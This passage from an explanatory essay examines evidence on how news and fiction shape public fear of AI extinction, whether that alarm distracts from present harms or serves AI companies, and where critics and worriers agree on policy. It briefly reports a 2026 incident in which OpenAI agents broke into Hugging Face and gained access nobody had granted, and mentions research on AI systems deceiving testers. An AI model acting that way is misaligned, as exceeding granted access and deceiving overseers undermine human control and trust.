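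The Existential Risk Observatory's second test offers some evidence on whether the source of a news item matters. According to *AI X-risk in the News*, 350 Americans each saw one of seven news items in April 2023. More than 80% of those who saw items from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55 to 62% for Fox News. On a scale from 0 to 10, concern rose by 1.3 to 1.5 points for the more trusted outlets and by 0.7 to 0.9 for Fox. The Observatory concludes that reputable sources are more effective.

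The estimates of extinction risk fit that conclusion less well. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average by 11 points and another *Time* article raised it by only about 4, while the Fox video raised it by about 8. The outlets also published different material, so what looks like the effect of a better reputation could be the effect of a better argument. Only 50 people saw each item. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for each average would be 1.96 × 20 ÷ √50 ≈ 5.5 points, and even the gap between the two *Time* articles could be due to chance.

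In AI Impacts' test, the argument from expert opinion did worst of all. A commenter on the results pointed out that participants read that experts put the risk at around 5%, while their own estimates averaged 24%, so many of them had reason to lower theirs. Messengers may still matter, then, because telling people what experts think can reassure them if the experts are less worried than they are.

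None of these tests compared the same text under different names or with different pictures, so we cannot tell from them whether the messenger matters more than the image. The evidence slightly favours the messenger, but mainly because nobody tested the pictures.

### The three claims

The claim that fiction makes people afraid has little support. Young and Carpenter found no general effect of reminding people of science fiction, and older adults who remembered more robots from films were calmer. But this research was about weapons and household robots. Whether a lifetime of watching science fiction films has made people more afraid of extinction from AI has not been tested.

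The claim that fiction makes people fear the wrong thing has better support, at least when it comes to what they imagine. A quarter of the people who described AI to Cave and colleagues mentioned robots, and students in Budapest drew on film plots when asked to imagine the worst. But those students mostly did not expect the plots to come true, and the British public worried at least as much about being replaced as about being overpowered. Whether films cause people to worry about the wrong danger has not been tested either.

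The claim that fiction makes people dismiss the real argument for existential risk matters most to researchers such as Russell, but it is also untested. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. This is plausible, because the students they studied tended to place such dangers a century or two away. But the students were discussing films and their own imagined futures, and nobody presented them with the argument for existential risk and recorded their responses.

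## Does alarm about extinction serve the AI companies or distract from present harms?

Critics of the growing alarm about extinction say it draws attention and money away from harm that AI is already doing. They also say it benefits the companies that build AI, because it advertises the power of their products and encourages rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Both criticisms could be true even if the danger is real.

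### The distraction charge

Three days after the pause letter appeared in March 2023, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to it with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both lost their jobs at Google. The four had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* together. In their reply, published on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they accused the letter's supporters of ignoring three harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build products that enrich a few, synthetic text and images were flooding the world with false and prejudiced material, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

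They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". Such language, they argued, leads people to hold the machine responsible, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". If a chatbot invents a criminal record for somebody, for example, a reader who thinks of it as a mind may blame the chatbot rather than the company that released it.

The reply was unfair on one point, since even *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a critical blog post, credits the letter with identifying job losses and misinformation as risks. The deeper complaint was about priorities. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf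 of poorer countries. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models, and objects when wealthy people elsewhere treat extinction as the most important risk.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They argue that if AI is normal in this sense, then discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy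 matter far more than runaway machines.

They also disagree about policy, because protecting people from one danger can expose them to another. A government that feared superintelligence might license a handful of developers and ban powerful models that anyone can download. It could then watch those developers closely, but these rules would also concentrate power, one of the harms Gebru and her colleagues listed. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to spread access widely, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever existed.

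The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people can label a risk speculative and then give it low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, since a 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with that, because they want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty. The two sides disagree about drastic precautions in the meantime.

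Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to notice a system behaving badly in minor tasks long before they trust it with important ones. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents weakens this argument, because the agents gained access that nobody had granted them. But people discovered the break-in, and it did not lead to catastrophe.

Some researchers deny that people must choose between addressing present harms and future ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a population that no longer believes official information would be harder to protect from an engineered plague. On this view, reducing misinformation also helps prevent extinction. The argument covers only some present harms, though, and others, such as biased hiring software, are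 unjust whether or not they make extinction more likely.

### Do readers worry less about present harms?

If alarm about extinction distracts the public, people who have just read about extinction risk should worry less about bias, disinformation or jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, involved 4,800 Americans.

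In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not vary with the topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

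The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Scale | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
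| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How great their impact would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes go against the distraction charge, since people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms slightly higher. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of these would seem confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant.

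The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence of distraction in the study, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05). It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger. The p-value there, 0.45 before correction, implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the margin of error is

1.96 × 0.15 ≈ 0.29 points

The true change in the third experiment could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. That rules out a large distraction effect, but not a small one.

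The experiments have other limits. Five headlines are very little exposure compared with months of news, and participants came from a website that pays people to answer surveys. The ratings also did not make participants choose between risks. Someone can rate both extinction and job losses eight out of ten but may only have time to campaign on one of them. Still, the polls of autumn 2026 fit the same conclusion. After a summer of alarming news, Americans saw hacking and job losses as greater risks than extinction.

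### Money and lawmakers' time

The distraction charge concerns more than what individual readers worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether alarm about extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented.

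Politicians have spent some time on existential risk. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the subject reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. The editors of *Nature* responded that year by urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Britain's House of Lords later described apocalyptic fears as exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, and warned that such fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

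None of this proves that present harms received less attention. An hour that a minister spends on extinction takes time away from biased software only if she would otherwise have spent it on that, rather than on taxes or fisheries. Alarm can even bring present harms a larger audience. At the Washington forum in September 2026, Common Dreams reported, Bernie Sanders complained that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made nearly all the decisions about AI. Gebru and her colleagues had made much the same complaint in 2023. One speech is weak evidence of what a legislature does, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if alarm about extinction distracted from present harms.

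Donors can influence a field less visibly. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, received about €3.5 million in 2021 from the Musk Foundation, its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. She and her co-authors also called AI academics in general "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley".

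A donor can affect what the world learns by choosing which research to fund, without interfering with anyone's results. Suppose a foundation that fears extinction pays one team to study whether AI systems deceive their testers, and turns down another that wants to study how landlords use AI to reject tenants. Both teams may be honest, but ten years later researchers will know much more about deception than about tenant screening. The first team will also have trained students who consider deception important, and some of them will answer surveys of experts.

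Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI safety research concentrates on the harm AI systems could do, while researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use them. They do not blame donors for this gap. It is also unclear whether money given out of fear of extinction would otherwise have gone to research on bias, because people who want to prevent extinction might instead have spent it on reducing the risk from pandemics or nuclear weapons.

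### The self-interest charge

A company that warns about its own product may be boasting about it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that such warnings make safe AI look like something only a handful of firms could deliver, which helps those firms raise money. Max Junestrand, who himself runs an AI company, Legora, said in an interview about the summer's hacking incidents that part of the industry's message may be marketing that exaggerates what its systems can do.

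Critics also say that alarm about extinction helps AI companies use regulation to hold back competitors. When Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a partisan opinion column, accused him of this "anticompetitive regulatory capture". Whatever the large companies' motives, a compulsory safety test that costs $5 million would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up that has raised $10 million.

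AI companies did not invent the worry. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell, and Musk was funding safety research in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI that December. Warnings about extinction also may not have caused the investment boom. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people worry. But this history cannot show why chief executives repeat the warnings today.

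People who risked or lost something by giving their warnings are more convincing. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he refused to promise OpenAI that he would stay silent, and Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Coxon said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. OpenAI's agreements with departing staff are also hard to reconcile with a plan to use talk of extinction as advertising or as a diversion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that the agreements suggest the company wanted to restrict discussion of every kind of harm.

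The companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that self-interested companies opposed a California bill on AI safety, as did scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority. Dima (2026), in the Romanian news report *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, describes how Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, plays down the dangers and opposes new regulation. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, so it has a commercial reason to keep people calm. Anthropic, by contrast, has asked Congress to require every company to wait before using a new frontier model to build a better one.

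A rule's design determines who would gain from it. Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B. A six-month ban on training anything more powerful than A's latest model would stop A at once, while B could carry on and catch up after four months. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* made this objection to the 2023 letter, which set the limit at OpenAI's GPT-4 and was signed by people at companies that could have used the time to catch up. Requiring every company to wait 60 days would delay A and B equally and leave A's lead intact. Anthropic's proposal works this second way, so it would tend to protect whichever company is ahead, even if Amodei wants it only for safety.

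Other facts fit both readings. The short delay that Anthropic announced for its next model could be a real sacrifice or an easy way to look responsible. Companies also keep spending vast sums to build what they warn about. Critics see this as hypocrisy or, in the words of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), "fear-based marketing". The article's explanation is that the companies' staff work with unreleased models and really are alarmed by what they see, but the public has no way to check that either.

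Even if executives are sincere, their alarm can serve their companies. An executive who believes, as Coxon said Anthropic did, that his own laboratory is the only responsible one has a reason to raise more money and build faster.

The warnings seem to work badly as advertising to the public. Axios cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. Even PJ Media, which accuses Musk of wanting to hold back competitors, suggests that Harvard Business School teach the industry's message as an example of how not to sell a product. Investors may react differently, since they care more about how powerful the technology is than about how popular it is.

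### What the public makes of the warnings

A Politico poll in September 2026 asked Americans whether people in the AI industry who warn that AI could kill everyone mean what they say. About half thought the warnings were genuine and 26% thought they were marketing, according to The Express Tribune, which leaves roughly a quarter who gave neither answer. Landymore's conclusion that the public is "by and large" buying what AI leaders say is generous, since only about half thought the warnings were genuine.

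Politico also polled people in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and in every country more people considered the warnings sincere than considered them marketing. In the United States, Donald Trump's voters were more likely than Kamala Harris's to call them marketing. News reports differ about whose warnings the question described. The Express Tribune refers to AI leaders, while Dima refers to employees of AI laboratories, whom people may find easier to believe.

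The difference matters because Americans have little faith in the leaders. In the Quinnipiac University Poll later that month, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had not much, while 21% had some and only 3% had a lot. If both polls describe the public accurately, many people must believe the warnings and still distrust the leaders. With 50% in the first group and 74% in the second, the overlap is at least

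50% + 74% − 100% = 24%

People can reasonably accept that a chief executive is frightened of his own product and still not want him in charge of it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026), Musk's warnings impressed many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Engagious also reports that its first round of campaign messages, which relied on warnings from industry leaders, failed to make a plausible case for worrying about catastrophe.

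### Where the two camps agree

People who fear extinction and people who put present harms first want some of the same laws. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her colleagues supported its proposal to mark synthetic media so people can recognise it. They also wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for what their products generate.

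Narayanan and Kapoor list measures that would help whether or not superintelligence is possible, including transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They base the list on "resilience", the ability to limit harm and recover from it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes. Employees worried about extinction asked for whistleblower protection in 2024, and the researchers who wrote about an intelligence explosion in 2026 wanted companies to report more about their work.

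Outside audits would suit both camps too. Amodei has promised independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic. Gebru and her colleagues want governments to hold companies responsible, which would probably be hard if only the companies could inspect their systems. An auditor with access to a model can test it for both deception and racial bias.

The two sides stop agreeing when a measure would limit who may have powerful AI. Engagious found that people supported six policies it tested, including stricter export controls on AI chips, government safety tests, incident reports and a compulsory off switch. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such export controls because they think these limits are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few powerful organisations. They would rather cautiously promote competition and openly released models, and have governments prepare to change course if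 AI turns out not to be a normal technology. Those who fear superintelligence reply that nobody can recall a model once it is available for anyone to download.
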